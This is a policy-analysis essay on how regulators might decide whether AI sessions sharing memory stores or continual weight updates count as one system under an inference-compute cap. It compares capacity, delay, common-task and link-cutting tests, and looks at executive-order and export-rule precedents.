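The US government has already used a capacity test, for machines rather than sessions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report large computing clusters. Until officials set other conditions, a cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had connections of more than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", so A and C could belong to the same cluster if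 both were connected to B.

That threshold is far too high to cover shared notes. A session that reads 2,000 tokens an hour from a shared store receives only about 10 bits per second. If all 30 million sessions of the hypothetical service read from one store at this rate, the store would carry 0.3 gigabits per second, about one three-hundredth of the order's threshold for a single connection.

A threshold of one bit per second would include the store, but it would also include almost every other link that carries text. A link just below the threshold could still carry a short secret, such as a random 12-character password, which contains about 79 bits and would take about 80 seconds to send.

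#### Estimating the capacity of a weight update

Cursor's Tab model shows how a regulator might estimate the capacity of a link through weights. Jackson and colleagues report that the model handles 400 million requests a day, or about 4,600 a second. If every request led to a suggestion, and the user's response to each one gave the training process one bit, users would supply about 4,600 bits a second, or about 4 megabytes in a two-hour cycle.

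The real figure for these responses must be lower, because many requests produce no suggestion at all. A response also carries a full bit only if acceptance and rejection are equally likely. If users accept a proportion p of suggestions, the average information in each response is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

At an acceptance rate of 25%, this comes to 0.81 bits. At 10%, it is 0.47 bits, because the user says no so often that the answer is easier to predict.

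Even the upper figure of 4,600 bits a second is less than a twenty-millionth of the 100 gigabits per second in the executive order. By this measure, Tab's users are much less closely connected than the machines in a training cluster. There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison.

Training also uses the code around each suggestion. If a request contains 5,000 tokens of code at 18 bits each, 4,600 requests a second carry about 420 million bits a second, or 90,000 times the first estimate. The model certainly learns less than this, since a programmer's successive requests contain nearly the same code and training retains only part of it. Still, an inspector who knew only the number of requests would have a very wide range of estimates for how much the model learns.

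The other difficulty is that an update reaches every user at once, whereas a cable connects one machine to another. Suppose a million programmers use Tab, each making 400 requests a day. One programmer's responses pass at most 400 bits a day to any other programmer, or about 0.005 bits a second. But each programmer can receive up to 4,600 bits a second from all the others combined. A threshold of one bit per second would therefore exclude the link between any two users but include the link between one user and everybody else. The law would have to specify which to measure. The total entering a session is the better choice, because otherwise a company could stay below the threshold by spreading a link over more people.

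#### Capacity without speed

Capacity can also rank links in the wrong order for a speed limit, because it doesn't measure delay. Suppose a company retrains its model every quarter on a million conversations of 5,000 tokens each. Those conversations contain up to 9 × 10^10 bits, or about 11,500 bits a second over the quarter, which is more than a thousand times what a session reads from the shared store. A threshold of 100 bits a second would therefore include quarterly retraining, which can take months to pass on information, and leave out the store, which agents can search within seconds.

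A capacity test has a privacy advantage when it applies to hardware. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre suggests that oversight could rely on telemetry (automatic readings from the chips) without access to the data or the models. Telemetry can show how fast data moves between two machines, but not whether a paragraph entering a session came from another session or from the company handbook. An inspector applying a threshold low enough to cover notes would also have to examine the software and check that the operator had not split one link into several slower ones.

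### Working on the same job

The common-task test comes closest to Aguirre's worry about AI systems that combine into powerful groups. It would cover a thousand agents writing one program together, but not two tutoring sessions that use the same file of tips.

The test needs both conditions. If sessions only had to work on the same job, ten million sessions that each translated a different page of a library would count as one system, even if none of them saw another's page. If sessions only had to use one another's results, the broadband customer's session would be linked to an earlier customer's session because it benefited from that customer's router fix.

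The test leaves out competitors that never agree to cooperate, such as the rival companies' agents that learn from one record of failed experiments. It also depends on how broadly the regulator defines a job. A bank might describe its agents' work as 5,000 separate enquiries or as one job called customer service.

A developer could exploit this by dividing a project into thousands of small orders. One agent might be told to find chemicals that bind to a certain protein, and another to find cheap ways of making those chemicals. Neither order would mention a shared purpose. To detect this, an inspector would have to read the instructions and trace where the results went. That is much more intrusive than telemetry, and for ordinary customers it would mean letting a regulator read their conversations. But it would be easier than judging whether agents share a goal, because the orders and results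 are written down.

### Cutting the link

A regulator could support any of these tests with a measurement. Engineers would have the same model do the same kinds of tasks with the link and without it, using equal compute, and see how much its performance fell. One simple measure of dependence is

1 − (score without the link ÷ score with the link).

A result of 0 means the link made no difference, and a result of 1 means the sessions could do nothing without it. ShareMem's agents succeeded 29.1% of the time with other users' experience and 26.9% without it, so their dependence was about 0.08. The banking agent that received corrections scored 0.62, mostly because the same customers returned.

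How to cut the link depends on its type. For user memory, the engineers could use chats that ignore the user's history. For a store, they could give some sessions an empty copy. For a weight update, they could run an A/B test that keeps a random group of users on an older version. Cursor's published results for Tab are only a rough substitute for such a test, because Jackson and colleagues compare a new model with the previous one, which may differ in more than what it learned from users.

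A simple comparison would need about 6,500 tasks with the link and another 6,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in ShareMem at the usual 5% significance level. A popular service handles that many tasks in moments, but a company with a few dozen agents might need months.

Engineers should also cut the link for everyone in the test at the same time, because one user's contribution, such as a single thumbs up for GPT-4o, may be too small to detect.

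The result depends heavily on the tasks. A company that wanted its link to look weak could test the agents on recipes, which they can write well alone. Success rates can mislead even when nobody is cheating. If ten million agents find ten software flaws a day, they will still find ten after the engineers cut the store, so counting the flaws would show no dependence. But only one agent would then know about each flaw, instead of all ten million. The engineers would have to test what the agents could do with the flaws as well as count them.

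An inference cap limits compute, so it may be more useful to express the result in compute. Suppose ten million linked agents solve 1,000 problems a day, but only 800 after engineers cut the link. If output grows in proportion to the number of agents, the unlinked group would need 12.5 million agents to solve 1,000. The link is therefore equivalent to 2.5 million extra agents, or 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a quarter of the cap. A regulator could ignore links equivalent to less than some small share of a group's compute. This would exclude most of the trivial links that the any-path, delay and capacity tests include, but the regulator would need to choose the tasks itself and keep them secret from the company.

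### The six tests in seven cases

The table below uses a delay limit of one day and a capacity threshold of one bit per second. The threshold applies to the total information entering a session from other sessions. In the cases with a fleet or a store, agents can read one another's notes within seconds. Only the first two tests account for rounding errors and cache timing.

| Case | Any path | No human change | Customer boundary | Delay | Capacity | Common task |
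|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Yes, unless disproved | Yes, unless disproved | No | No | No | No |
| One user's memory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| One user's large fleet of agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Company store | Yes | For notes nobody rewrites | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Service-wide writable store | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
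| Quarterly retraining | Yes | Depends on whether prompts count | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Updates every few hours from all users | Yes | Depends on whether prompts count | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

At the executive order's threshold of 100 gigabits per second, every entry in the capacity column would change to "No".

A "Yes" does not mean the service breaks the cap. With the hypothetical model, most fleets and company stores are far too small to reach it, so leaving them out of the customer-boundary test makes little difference.

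The last three rows differ from the others because the mechanisms they describe can link all 30 million sessions. For these mechanisms, the choice of test decides whether the service is legal. Under the any-path, customer-boundary and capacity tests, the service is at three times the cap in all three cases. The delay test gives the same result for the writable store and the frequent updates, but not for quarterly retraining. The common-task test would usually let all three continue, since most users work on unrelated tasks.

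The any-path test could also put a service with no memory at three times the cap if the company could not prove that its users' sessions were independent.

For a limit on speed, the delay column looks the most sensible. It includes the cases in which sessions running now can build on one another's work and excludes the one in which they would have to wait months. But the delay test doesn't measure how much the sessions gain from the link, so a regulator would probably want to combine it with a link-cutting measurement.

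### Rules for a model that changes every day

Patel thinks it would be a mistake to lock in safety rules for AI now. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he points out that many proposals assume a company trains a model, checks its safety and then deploys it. If the company updates the model every day from millions of sessions, there is no longer a clear point between training and deployment for those checks. He argues that nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in five or ten, and that rules written today could entrench outdated or even counterproductive methods. If governments do want to evaluate AI companies, he would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections.

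The researcher scychan shares his premise and warns, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same.

Patel's objection is about safety evaluations and applies less directly to a speed limit, because a meter can measure FLOP/s whether or not the weights have changed. Aguirre's plan in *Keep the Future Human* also includes regular reporting. Companies would begin by documenting estimates of their compute every quarter, and would later attach a cryptographically verified total and rate to each output.

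The objection matters more for the rules on which sessions to add together, and some of the tests cope with it better than others.

The delay test is best suited to continual learning. If a company switched from quarterly retraining to daily updates, its users' sessions would start to count as linked under this test without any change in the law. The customer-boundary test also works, since it applies whether information crosses the boundary in a note or in the weights. The common-task test works in both cases too, as long as inspectors can still tell one job from another.

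The any-path test still makes sense for a model that changes daily, but a company's proof of independence might be out of date by the next inspection. The human-change test would be even harder to apply, because the company would have to keep separating people's words from AI text in a constant stream of training data.

Capacity thresholds go out of date most easily. In September 2024, less than a year after the executive order, the Commerce Department proposed raising the connection speed for reportable clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The version archived as AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. The order had sensibly required officials to revise the technical conditions regularly. But President Trump revoked it in January 2025,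 and a later order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under it.

#### What a quarterly inspection could check

Patel's inspections would suit a model that changes slowly. If a company released a new version every five hours, it would produce about 430 versions between quarterly inspections, or 144 between monthly ones. An inspector who tested only the current version would miss nearly all of them. The inspector would need logs showing what sessions read and wrote, when each version went into use and which sessions supplied its training data.

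Link-cutting would work well as part of such an inspection. After a year of continuous updates, a company may have no version of its model that is free of its users' influence, but it could save a checkpoint at each inspection and compare it with the current version at the next. The comparison would show how much the service had improved since the last inspection, though engineers would have to work out how much of that came from its users and how much from other training.

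A regulator could also approve a company's plan for updating its model instead of approving every version. The company would state how often it intended to update the weights, whose sessions it would use and how many would go into each update. Inspectors would check whether it had kept to the plan, and the company would need permission to switch from monthly updates to hourly ones.

Rules on computing hardware show that lawmakers can write requirements of this kind. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have notified the government every quarter of large training runs and clusters planned for the next six months. Companies that had answered an earlier government survey would have had to report only additions, updates and changes (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered plans to build clusters or train models, not models that learn from use, but it would have made companies report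 planned changes on a fixed schedule.

Under the November 2026 export rule, a data centre must get a licence if it begins to supply large amounts of computing power to the restricted companies after its chips arrive, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days to get one. An inference cap could treat links between sessions the same way, so a company that launched with separate memories would need approval before letting all its users' agents write to one store.

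The export rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value it processes. Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold applies to the compute of a single data centre or the combined compute of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The definition depends on what the connection does, not on how much data it carries.

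The 20 data centres in the earlier example could meet that definition if they shared their workloads and copied users' memories to one another. But a company may copy memories between sites only so that each user can reach their own from anywhere, in which case the users' sessions would remain separate even though the data centres were linked. A regulator could use the functional approach for an inference cap, but would have to apply it to what sessions can read from one another. The export definition may also change, since the government is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the method of adding up compute as one of the main points for the industry to raise.
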